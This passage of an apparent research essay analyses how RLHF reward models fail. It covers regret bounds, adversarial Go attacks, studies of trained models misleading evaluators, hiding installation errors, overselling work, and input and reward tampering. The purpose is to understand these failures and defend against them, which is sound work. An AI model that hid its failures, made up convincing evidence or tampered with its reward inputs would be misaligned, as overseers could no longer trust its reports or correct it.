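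They show that if every possible situation has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the error may have to be extremely small if the data rarely contain the situations that matter.

Suppose a developer accepts an average error of 0.1%, and all the outputs of some bad policy make up less than 0.1% of the data. A reward model could give those outputs the highest possible reward, score everything else exactly right, and still meet that standard. Training could then select the bad policy, since no other policy would earn a higher reward.

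Collecting the data differently may not help. If more than 1,000 bad policies have outputs that don't overlap, those outputs can't each make up 0.1% or more of the data, because the total would exceed 100%. At least one policy must fall below the limit, however the developer distributes the labels. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty.

These are worst-case results for problems with a finite number of situations and actions. They show that a reward model with a low average error *could* have its errors in the most harmful places, but a real network's errors may be elsewhere. The results also assume that policy training finds the policy with the highest reward, which real training seldom does, and that the data is fixed, whereas a repair round adds labels where the current policy is going wrong. Repair may work quickly if there are few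 bad policies, or if correcting one also corrects the others. But if there are thousands and each needs its own correction, training can lead to another bad policy after each repair.

### Go programs trained against their attackers

Go can be used to measure how well corrections generalize when labels are free and always right, because the rules determine who won. In *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, researchers trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary won 94 of 100 games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it was trained with only 8% as much computing as KataGo.

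The researchers found two exploits. In the first, an adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. After they fixed this, the next adversary made so little progress that they considered stopping its training. They left it running because they had spare computers, and a few days later it began to win with a new strategy. It lured KataGo into building a circular group of stones that looked safe but that the adversary could capture. The strategy is simple enough that a human amateur can learn it and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

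Fixing a flaw did make attacks take more training. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an adversary needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively against the original program. Against a hardened version it needed 20 times as much, but that was still only 6% of KataGo's training time.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked three programs:

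| Defense | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions constructed by hand from known attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against newly trained adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of network, called a vision transformer | 78% |

Training against known attacks gave the programs some protection from those attacks, but not from new ones. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the circular group. The programs had learned to recognize particular versions of the group without learning the rule for when such a group is safe. As in the 20-feature example, the corrections covered individual combinations when they should have covered a feature.

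KataGo is a player, not a reward model, so this is only an analogy. The analogy probably makes repair look harder than it is in one way, because KataGo's adversary trains only to beat it, while a language model usually starts with sensible answers and a KL penalty can keep it near them. But repairing a reward model is harder in another way, because its labels have to come from people, who can make mistakes.

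Training a policy directly gives similar evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried to make Anthropic's older Claude models misbehave less on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better and cut its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act and why also helped.

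This experiment suggests that the kind of examples can matter as much as how many there are, though it corrected a policy, and a reward model may respond differently. A developer could test whether a reward model generalizes further if it learns from the labelers' reasons as well as their choices.

### Is fragility only a labeling cost?

Adam Gleave, who proposed the rollback method, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, debated in 2023 how much this fragility matters. Gleave had co-written *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which warned that a policy might exploit its reward model faster than people could correct it. Greenblatt thought the problem amounted to needing more labels.

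In Greenblatt's view, a reward model only has to judge the current policy's outputs well enough to guide the next stretch of training, rather than be right about every input. If the policy finds an exploit, people will see it in the outputs they label, and the reward model will learn to reject it. The policy may then find another exploit, but each correction lets training go a little further. This assumes that people recognize the exploits they see.

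Gleave agreed with most of this for ordinary RLHF with online feedback. He thought that at worst the policy would keep moving from one exploit to another, making it useless but probably not very dangerous. His main reply was that the number of labels could itself be a serious problem. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes well, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually, as in the last row of the table above. In that case, people might as well judge the policy's outputs directly instead of using a reward model.

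Greenblatt answered that RLHF was already popular commercially, that the need for labels didn't seem to be a major obstacle, and that companies had a strong incentive to reduce that need. Gleave replied that people mostly hear about the tasks where RLHF works. On tasks where it needs too many labels, companies might use a cheaper and less reliable reward instead. He also doubted that current models were as well aligned as they could be with unlimited high-quality labels, which would mean the shortage was already doing harm.

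The experiments so far support parts of both views. As Greenblatt would predict, online labels prevented lasting exploitation in Atari games, and repeated rounds improved the reward models in Wolf and colleagues' simulations. But the gains in those simulations shrank after three rounds, and nobody has shown that the number of labels stays manageable as training gets longer. A useful experiment would measure how many human labels it takes to keep a policy improving for 200 steps, then 400, then 800. Greenblatt's view would look right if the number of labels doubled each time, and Gleave's concern would be justified if it grew much faster.

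Greenblatt also pointed out that a developer can avoid training a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without one. Gleave suspected that this hides the problem and doesn't remove it. The exact solution to the usual training objective helps to explain why. Rearranging it gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x

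A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, which can also generalize wrongly from the preference pairs it was trained on. The policy can still drift toward outputs that people never compared, even though it has no separate reward model whose errors it could exploit.

#### Would larger models solve the problem?

Greenblatt expected larger models to need fewer labels, because that had been the trend and he saw no particular reason for it to reverse. Gleave suggested that it could reverse if developers want a model to do something far better than any person in its training data. A pretrained model may already be able to do many of the things that people want, in which case RLHF only has to bring out the right behavior, and this gets easier with size because larger models can do more. But to go far beyond the people in the training data, RLHF may have to teach a new ability,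 which could require much longer training and many more labels. One reply in the discussion was that a model might have to be smarter than the people who wrote its training data in order to predict them well, so it could already have the ability.

Later evidence suggests that size helps most when combined with adversarial training. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that robustness clearly improved with size in models trained on attacks, but improved little in models trained only on clean data. This supports Greenblatt's expectation that each correction will help more in a larger model. It also means that developers can't rely on size instead of corrections.

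The Go results are less encouraging, since KataGo was already far better than any person at its task. In the comments on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers wrote that the experiments had made him expect scale to improve robustness less than he had thought. But Go programs are narrow, and a language model that understands why an answer is bad may generalize from a label in ways that KataGo can't. In a larger system, the policy will usually be more capable too, so the reward model has to improve faster than the policy's ability to find the reward model's errors.

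#### Does a brief exploit do lasting harm?

Greenblatt thought that most exploits of this kind would be harmless apart from making the policy less useful. They should also appear early, because a model doesn't have to be very capable to find them. He thought companies would want to fix them. He did not expect occasional rewards for fooling a reward model to make a policy generalize very differently. But he listed some ways he could be wrong, such as that a model might learn to lie by practicing on the reward model.

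This was close to Gleave's worry that correcting a harmful tendency might teach the policy to hide it. But Gleave later wrote that his argument didn't depend on this. He would still be concerned about the reward model even if developers restarted the policy from scratch after every update.

The answer probably depends on the exploit. A policy rewarded for gibberish has learned little that would be useful elsewhere, but one rewarded for claiming to have checked its work has learned that a false claim can earn reward, which could carry over to many other tasks. Some of Wolf and colleagues' policies never recovered from an exploit, and OpenAI's models kept up a harmless habit of mentioning goblins after the original reward was gone. Neither case involved a policy that learned to conceal anything, so they support only the weaker claim that the damage can last.

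A developer has good reason to pay for rollback or to search for failures before training if lasting harm is likely, but otherwise correcting exploits as they appear should be much cheaper. Gleave thought that making models fully robust was probably intractable, and was most interested in systems that wouldn't need to be. More than a year later, in his talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), he still described current systems' vulnerability to attack as far from solved.

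## When people cannot judge the input correctly

In arguing for collecting more labels, Greenblatt assumed that people recognize an exploit when they see one. If they don't, training on more of their labels reinforces the reward model's mistake.

A well-known case is the simulated robot hand mentioned earlier, which only appeared to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

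In such a case, better labels are enough if the reward model receives the exact positions of the hand and the object, because it can then learn to distinguish a grasp from a near miss. Better labels cannot help if it receives only the flat image, in which a real grasp and a fake one look the same.

### One log, two outcomes

Suppose an AI agent installs a program and the reward model scores the log. If the agent redirects error messages away from the log, a failed installation leaves no error messages there, just like a clean one. Let a clean installation be worth 1 and a failed one 0.

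Both outcomes produce the same silent log, so they must get the same score r. If a share p of silent logs come from clean installations, the average squared error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest when r = p. If 90% of silent logs are clean, 0.9 is the right score. Now suppose the policy learns to hide errors, and only 20% are clean. A score of 0.9 is then 0.7 too high on average. Retraining on perfectly accurate new labels would lower it to 0.2, which is right on average but underrates every clean installation by 0.8. No function of the log alone can do better, however many labels people provide.

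The lower score doesn't stop the policy from hiding errors either. Suppose installations succeed half the time, a visible error earns 0, and a silent log earns r. An agent that leaves its errors visible averages r/2, while an agent that hides them earns r every time. Hiding errors therefore doubles the reward whether r is 0.9 or 0.2. The advantage disappears only when a silent log scores no better than a visible error, and then a clean installation earns no more than a failed one.

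### Why penalties on visible failures favor hidden ones

The same thing can happen in any task where people catch only some of the failures. Suppose that on a hard task, 5% of the starting policy's outputs succeed, 15% fail in ways people miss, and 80% fail visibly. People approve the first two groups, so the reward model scores those outputs 1 and the visible failures 0.

In the exact solution to the training objective, outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. If τ is 0.1, visible failures almost vanish, and the policy succeeds 25% of the time, up from 5%, and fails unnoticed 75% of the time. The approval rate rises from 20% to nearly 100%.

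An easier task is much safer. If the starting policy succeeds 60% of the time, fails unnoticed 5% of the time and fails visibly otherwise, training brings it to about 92% success and 8% unnoticed failure. The danger depends on the ratio of unnoticed failures to successes, which is likely to be highest on the tasks that are hardest for the policy.

This calculation assumes that people like an unnoticed failure exactly as much as a success. If they like it more, perhaps because a made-up answer sounds more certain than an honest one, training will also push the policy from successes toward failures. Repair rounds don't help, because people approve of the unnoticed failures in every round.

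### A theorem about partial observation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, the policy has access to everything relevant about its situation, while the person comparing its behavior sees only a record. The person forms a belief from each record by assigning a probability to every history that could have produced it. The person then tends to prefer the record with the higher expected value, with the same noise as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

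Write G(s) for the true value of a history s. Ordinary RLHF doesn't learn G. With unlimited comparisons, it learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = the average of G over the histories that the person believes could have produced the record of s

Let J be the average of G over a policy's behavior, and J_obs the average of G_obs. The first measures how good the policy is, and the second how good it looks. The person can be wrong in two directions:

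- overestimation error: E⁺ = G_obs − G when this is positive, and otherwise 0
- underestimation error: E⁻ = G − G_obs when this is positive, and otherwise 0

The paper defines two kinds of bad behavior by comparing a policy with the best possible one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the best one, and people overestimate it more on average. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the policy less, but it is actually worse because it sacrifices too much performance to make a good impression.

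The main theorem assumes that each history always produces the same record. It compares a policy that is best according to J_obs but not J with one that is best according to J but not J_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. Averaged over any policy's behavior,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The policy from RLHF has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, the RLHF policy must cause more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs meets the first definition, and less underestimation with a lower J meets the second.

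Because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect policy training, more labels or computing can't remove the problem. The theorem does not show how much harm results, and it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best is also the best. Lang and colleagues extend the result to DPO. The word "deceptive" does not imply intent. In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a coauthor of the paper, explains that a policy can fit the definition after learning by trial and error what makes people believe good things.

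A software example shows how the person's suspicions affect the outcome. An agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. If that attempt fails, the agent loses 5 points. If it also hides the error, the log looks as if it never tried. A person who thinks hidden errors are unlikely will therefore rate that log close to 1, when the true value is −4, and the agent learns to hide errors.

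In the other example, a successful installation prints nothing by default. If the person suspects that an empty log means the agent skipped the work, the policy learns to print a long, detailed log that the person would rather not read. Too much suspicion therefore leads to wasted effort, just as too much trust leads to hidden failures.

In this model, the person's belief depends on the record but not on the policy that produced it. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the person knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. In the earlier installation example, that person would value a silent log at 1 if it came from the honest agent, but at only 0.5 if it came from the agent that hides errors. Each agent would average 0.5, so hiding errors would gain nothing. But people can't know a policy this well, and a reward model that receives only the log can't adjust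 its score to the policy.

### Correcting for what people believed

If a developer knew what people thought had happened when they gave a label, the developer could apply the label to that outcome instead of the actual one. For instance, the evaluators who praised the robot hand thought it had grasped an object, when it was only hovering in front of it. Their label is correct evidence that grasping is good, and the mistake is to apply it to hovering.

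Lang and colleagues work out when this is possible. Suppose a person believes a silent log has a 90% chance of coming from a clean installation and scores it 0.9. The score fits values of 1 for a clean installation and 0 for a hidden failure, but it also fits values of 0 for a clean installation and 9 for a hidden failure. More scores for the same log can't rule out the second explanation.

A record that suggests different odds can. Suppose another log contains a warning, so the person thinks a clean installation is only 50% likely and gives it 0.5. With c for the value of a clean installation and h for that of a hidden failure,

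0.9c + 0.1h = 0.9

0.5c + 0.5h = 0.5

and the only solution is c = 1 and h = 0. The developer has learned the value of each outcome although the person never knew which one had occurred. To use these values in training, the reward model must see more than the person did, because it still has to know which outcome it is scoring.

The researchers tested this with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action in all four settings, while training that accounted for the beliefs led to the best one in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine the values. They also prove that when the feedback does determine the values, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the values.

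But nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead assumes that people judge an output by a few features, such as whether code is valid and whether it has a security flaw. Each feature has a value, and a person's rating is the sum of the values of the features they believe are present.

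In one of their examples, a person approves valid code without noticing its security flaw. If the person never notices such a flaw in any example, the ratings contain no information about how much the flaw matters, and a reward that favors insecure code fits them as well as the correct reward does. A single example in which the person notices the flaw fixes this. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a flaw is worth −5. The person rates the code 2 when they miss the flaw and −3 when they notice it, so the flaw must be worth −5, and the first example should also have received −3.

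The correction works only if the developer knows that the person missed the flaw in the first example. A developer who assumed that the person saw the flaw in both examples would have ratings of 2 and −3 for code with the same features, and might average them to −0.5. The correction also requires that people notice every serious fault at least sometimes.

Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate what people believe. In one version, a model would read only what the person saw, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical evaluator, and the developer would use the model's internal representations to fit a simple reward to the human ratings. The developer would then apply the same reward to a model that reads the full history. They call part of this speculative and did not test it. The approach seems most promising when people only lacked information, because the developer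 can withhold the same information from the model while fitting the reward. It is harder to make the model imitate people who had the information but did not understand it.

### Do trained policies mislead people?

The theory suggests that misleading behavior is likely, but not how common it is. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks with human evaluators. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

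The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so as a substitute they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Real evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, and their verdicts matched the substitute's almost as well as they matched one another's.

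| Reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the policies were barely more accurate. With the first reward model, the evaluators' judgments were less accurate than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, so they had not become careless.

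The trained policies failed in ways that were harder to spot. When answering questions, they made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case, a trained policy's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original policy's program passed 58.3% of them, but its error was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the policy misled people much less often, so the faulty reward was an important cause of these failures.

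Researchers dispute how much this applies to ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of passages that averaged 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to choose the right answer. The policy therefore had little chance of being right, and the reward model could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

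Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately given only part of each passage, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help and that the paper didn't mention the restriction.

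The critique seems right about the questions. That experiment is weak evidence about a well-run training process, but decent evidence about what happens when a reward model isn't given the information that determines the right answer. The critique doesn't refute all of the original result, because the critics did not rerun the programming experiment, where shortened problem descriptions affected about a third of cases, or repeat the human evaluations. A policy with 72% accuracy could still give very convincing wrong answers the other 28% of the time.

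Other evidence suggests the problem isn't limited to this setup. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), an assistant based on Llama-3-8B had information that a feature was good, that it was bad, or that its quality was unknown. Before RLHF, the assistant claimed the feature was good in 11.8% of cases where it was bad and 20.9% of cases where its quality was unknown. RLHF made such claims more common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that current systems oversell their work and leave out problems, mostly on large tasks and those a program can't easily check. We would expect this pattern if training rewarded unnoticed failures, but the pattern alone doesn't establish the cause.

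### Improving the record

The most direct remedy is to give people and the reward model more information. After each installation, the developer could run a short program that uses the new software and add the result to the log. Clean installations and hidden failures would then produce different logs and could get different scores, so hiding an error would no longer be rewarded.

Occasional careful inspections are not enough if the reward model still sees only the original log. It could learn from them that 20% of silent logs are clean, but it could not identify which ones. Old labels may also be impossible to correct, because nobody can tell whether a silent log was clean unless the developer saved the machine's state.

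Emmons told Filan that tools for investigating an agent's work cost money to build and take up evaluators' time, but that better feedback could justify both. An added check works only if it is thorough and the policy can't tamper with it. If the test is short, a policy can learn to satisfy it without doing the job, as happened with the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### When checking is harder than doing

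Sometimes the record is complete, but judging it takes more work than producing it. Paul Christiano gives the example of a policy that is asked to draw an original picture but copies an existing one and makes some changes. The policy needs to look at only one picture, while a judge may have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Even a judge much smarter than the policy could miss the copying.

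The policy has information about its own action that the judge lacks, so an obvious response is to give the judge that information. If the system records which pictures the policy looked at, the judge can compare them with the drawing. But if the policy memorized the picture in training and copied it from its weights, no such record exists. *Informed oversight* makes the related point that a judge who could see a system's thought processes would have all of the system's information but would need to understand how the system works.

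Reading a network's internal state has had mixed results. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the policy from ordinary RLHF. One possible reason is that the policy had learned only what tends to win approval, so it had no internal signal for "this program is wrong".

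A developer can also train the policy to explain its work. William Saunders discusses a proposal in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* to reward a policy for the judge's rating plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. The two parts conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a copied picture earns 8 points if the judge thinks it is original and 2 if the judge knows it is a copy. The policy then scores higher by explaining honestly only if the honest explanation earns more than 6 extra points. Someone also has to check that the explanation is complete, which may be as hard as checking the picture.

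Another option is to punish copying so heavily that even rare detection deters it. If an undetected copy gains 3 points and judges catch one copy in 50, the penalty has to be almost 150 points for copying to lose points on average. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* studies how to deter actions that are hard to detect. It assumes, among other things, that some hint from a known set would always expose the concealment, and it leaves open how to estimate the chance of detection. Large penalties also make false accusations much more harmful, and could teach a policy to avoid any drawing that resembles another.

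### Help from other AI systems

AI assistants can make checking easier. They could search millions of pictures for a match, or point out a bug that a tired evaluator would miss. Lang and Forré cite research in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries. People then have to decide whether to trust the critic. One way to address this is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person judges. In experiments on reading comprehension, training debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

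This is compatible with the finding that RLHF made arguments more misleading, because in a debate an opponent has a reason to expose a false argument. The opponent still has to find the flaw and explain it in a way the judge can follow. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where it would matter most for repair.

An assistant cannot recover information that is missing from what it sees. A critic that sees only the log with no error messages is as uncertain as the person. If the critic can also read the commands, it may notice that the agent redirected its error messages. Developers should therefore give an assistant as much of the record as possible, even if no person has time to read it all.

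### Withholding reward when people can't tell

When people can't judge an output, they could say so. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues left these "can't judge" answers out of the data, which leaves any undeserved score in place. A stricter rule would give an output no reward unless people can confirm it is good.

Giving an unclear record "no reward" has to mean scoring it no higher than a visible failure. If a visible failure scores -5 and an unclear record scores 0, the policy still gains 5 points by hiding the failure. If both get the same low score, the policy gains nothing by hiding and can earn more by providing evidence of success. In the installation example, it might run the new software and print the result.

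The drawback of this rule is overjustification. Emmons told Filan that as a child he would carry a broom through the living room on his way to another room, just so his parents would see that he was cleaning. A policy under this rule would likewise spend effort on being seen to work. It would also avoid good work that it can't prove is good, such as an original drawing, because nobody can rule out that the drawing is a copy.

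The rule also depends on people knowing when they can't tell. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, evaluators accepted wrong arguments with complete confidence more often after the model was trained, and they would not have labeled those arguments "can't tell". In the programming task, most of the increase in wrongly accepted programs came from ones that evaluators accepted with 75% confidence, so requiring complete confidence could have excluded many of them. But a policy trained under that requirement would earn reward for making people completely confident, whether or not its programs worked.

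## Why limiting control over inputs can protect a flawed reward model

When people can't supply correct labels, a developer can leave the reward model unchanged and keep the policy away from inputs that the reward model gets wrong. Training applies the reward model only to inputs that the policy brings about, so errors on other inputs do no harm. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, for example, policies that almost never triggered the judges' flaws at the start of training did not exploit them over 300 training steps.

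A policy's reachable inputs are those it can cause its reward model to receive. Shrinking this set is an alternative to correcting the reward model on every input.

### How much the policy can lose

Suppose a robot has to tidy a room, and a reward model scores the image from a camera on a low shelf.

| Outcome | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot tidies the whole room | 1 | 1 |
| The robot tidies most of the room | 0.8 | 0.7 |
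| The robot puts a photograph of a tidy room in front of the camera | 0 | 5 |

A policy that can bring about all three outcomes will choose the photograph, which is worthless. If the developer moves the camera to the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, the policy will tidy the whole room, even though the reward model is as wrong about photographs as before.

More generally, let V(x) be the true value of an outcome and r(x) its score, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every reachable outcome. Let a be the reachable outcome with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

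V(a) ≥ r(a) − e ≥ r(b) − e

r(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

so the policy's choice is at most 2e worse than the best it could have done. With the camera on the ceiling, e is 0.1 and the policy can lose at most 0.2, though in this case it loses nothing. With the camera on the shelf, e is 5, and a limit of 10 means nothing when values run from 0 to 1. If training stops short of the highest score, the shortfall adds to the possible loss.

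Ranking the reachable outcomes correctly is enough only if the policy can choose an outcome with certainty. Suppose three outcomes are worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.3 and 0, which is the right order. A risky plan with equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an average score of 0.5. It beats a safe plan for the middle outcome, which scores 0.3, although the safe plan is worth 0.8 and the risky one only 0.5. The 2e limit also covers risky plans, because an average of several errors can't exceed the largest of them.

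Skalse and colleagues studied when such reversals are avoidable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank any two policies in opposite orders. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, an imperfect reward is always hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. For a finite set of policies, there is always an imperfect but useful reward that never reverses the true order, given a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added. This supports restricting the policy, but it proves only that a safe imperfect reward exists, not that a reward model trained on human labels is one.

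#### Restrictions, penalties and labels

A KL penalty also makes strange outputs unlikely, but it doesn't make them impossible. Suppose the starting policy often tidies the whole room and uses the photograph once in a billion attempts. The photograph scores four points higher, so with τ at 0.1 the exact solution multiplies its relative probability by exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷, and the policy uses it almost every time. With τ at 1, the factor is only 55 and the photograph stays rare. But the policy then also learns little about tidying, because a fully tidied room scores only 0.3 points higher than a mostly tidied one, which multiplies its relative probability by just 1.35. If the photograph is unreachable, its probability is zero at any τ, so the developer can use a weak penalty.

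Restrictions can also reduce labeling time. In the earlier example of 20 interacting yes-or-no features, one person would need almost nine years to label every combination. If the developer prevents the policy from varying ten of the features, 1,024 combinations remain, and one person can label them in about 17 hours.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2e limit compares the policy's choice only with other reachable outcomes. If the developer protects the camera by confining the robot to part of the room, the robot can tidy only most of it. The policy then makes the best reachable choice and still loses 0.2. The full limit on the loss is therefore

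(best value without the restriction − best reachable value) + 2e

and a restriction improves this worst case only if it lowers 2e by more than the value it excludes. That cost depends on the restriction and the task.

The developer can also be wrong about what is reachable. If the robot can climb on a chair and hold the photograph up to the ceiling, e is 5, not 0.1. A more capable policy can reach more, so tests with a weak policy are poor evidence of what a strong one can reach. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses. This seriously limits the fallback, but it is a reason to re-examine restrictions as policies improve rather than abandon them.

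Another difficulty is that e is the largest error on any reachable input, while tests usually measure an average. A result from Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, is easier to apply. In simplified form, it is

true value of the policy ≥ its average score − the average size of the error on its own behavior

If a trained policy has an average score of 0.9, and careful inspection of its outputs finds an average error of 0.05, its true value is at least 0.85, apart from sampling error. This bound doesn't depend on the error on outputs the policy doesn't produce. It doesn't establish whether a better policy was available, and it fails if the inspectors misjudge the outputs.

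### Input tampering

The photograph causes a special kind of error because it changes how the image relates to the room. If it is good enough, the reward model can't distinguish it from a tidy room and, as with the silent installation logs, must score both the same. A tidy room is worth 1 and the photograph 0, so the score is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. That makes 2e at least 1, which is the full range of values, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A camera that can't see under the bed causes a similar problem without any tampering, but a policy that can tamper can create new blind spots.

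Everitt and colleagues model this by writing the observation at time t as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

Here S_t is the state of the world, and Θ_t describes how the parts of it that matter for the task determine the observation. The agent's actions can change Θ_t, and some change is normal, such as when a robot turns its head. Input tampering means pushing Θ_t outside the range that the designer intended. The definition refers to the parts that matter for the task because a camera behind a photograph still records whatever is in front of it, as it did before, even though its image no longer shows how tidy the room is.

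Many exploits don't involve input tampering. The boat that circled the lagoon for points did hit its targets, and the reward function recorded the hits accurately. By contrast, it would be input tampering if a self-driving car stopped driving because a bug in its GPS receiver made it appear to have arrived.

The main example from Everitt and colleagues is a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. The agent can push rocks and diamonds, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent and the reward function receive a view of only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles change this view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to a visible tile, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to its camera lens, and an attempt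 to add a fifth clears them all. The agent earns the most by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper. Arrows lead from the agent's action to Θ, from Θ to the observation, and from the observation to the reward. If a design removes every such path, tampering can't raise the reward, however capable the agent is. A remaining path means only that tampering could raise the reward, because the reward function might ignore the change.

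Human labels offer some protection as long as the agent can't interfere with them. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that controls what its reward model observes but not what people report. If the agent fools the reward model, people report that the situation is bad, the reward model lowers its score, and the agent has to do something useful or find another way to fool it. This is much like a repair round, and whether it works depends on how fast the reward model learns and how easily the agent finds new ways to fool it. It can't work in the gridworld if the reward model receives only the latest view, because a fake diamond looks just like a real one.

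### Rewards based on the whole history

One remedy is to let the reward depend on everything the agent has observed and done. In the gridworld, this history shows that the agent walked over the tile that adds fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can avoid input tampering whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the history shows whether the agent has followed it, and the reward function can reward only that behavior. In the gridworld, the agent would earn a reward only for taking one step up, then moving right, and then stopping. Such a policy usually doesn't exist in a random or unfamiliar environment unless the observations contain some information about the task.

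This proves that a suitable reward exists but doesn't help much in building one. A developer who could specify that reward could more easily program the policy directly. A useful reward function has to reward success however the agent achieves it, and the number of possible histories grows very fast. With four moves available at each step, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 moves. A learned reward model would have to generalize to nearly all of them from a small number of labels, and policy training would again favor the histories that it scores too high. Still, a longer record can distinguish cases that look identical at the end.

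### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

Another remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, as Bill Hibbard proposed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). An agent that plans ahead can use a predictive model to forecast what it will observe if it acts in a certain way. The model summarizes the past in a belief state, such as a list of probabilities for where the diamonds are or the internal activity of a neural network. The reward function receives the belief state instead of the observation, and the agent uses observations only to keep its beliefs accurate.

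In the gridworld, the agent sees its surroundings before it tampers, and it can clear its view later. Its model has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what the agent will see when the view is clear again. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the real diamonds are, adding a fake one doesn't increase the reward.

Everitt and colleagues argue that such an agent would not tamper with its beliefs instead, because it chooses plans according to its *current* beliefs about the future. Suppose it can either deliver one diamond or alter its memory so that it will later believe it has delivered four. Its current model predicts that altering its memory would deliver no diamonds, so it delivers the real one. An agent that maximized the number of diamonds it would later believe it had delivered would alter its memory.

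Everitt and colleagues add that the question may be subtler for agents that don't plan with an explicit model. These include language models trained by ordinary RLHF, since training reinforces outputs that scored well. If the score were based on a policy's beliefs after it had acted, training could reinforce self-deception, so the argument needs further work before it applies to these systems.

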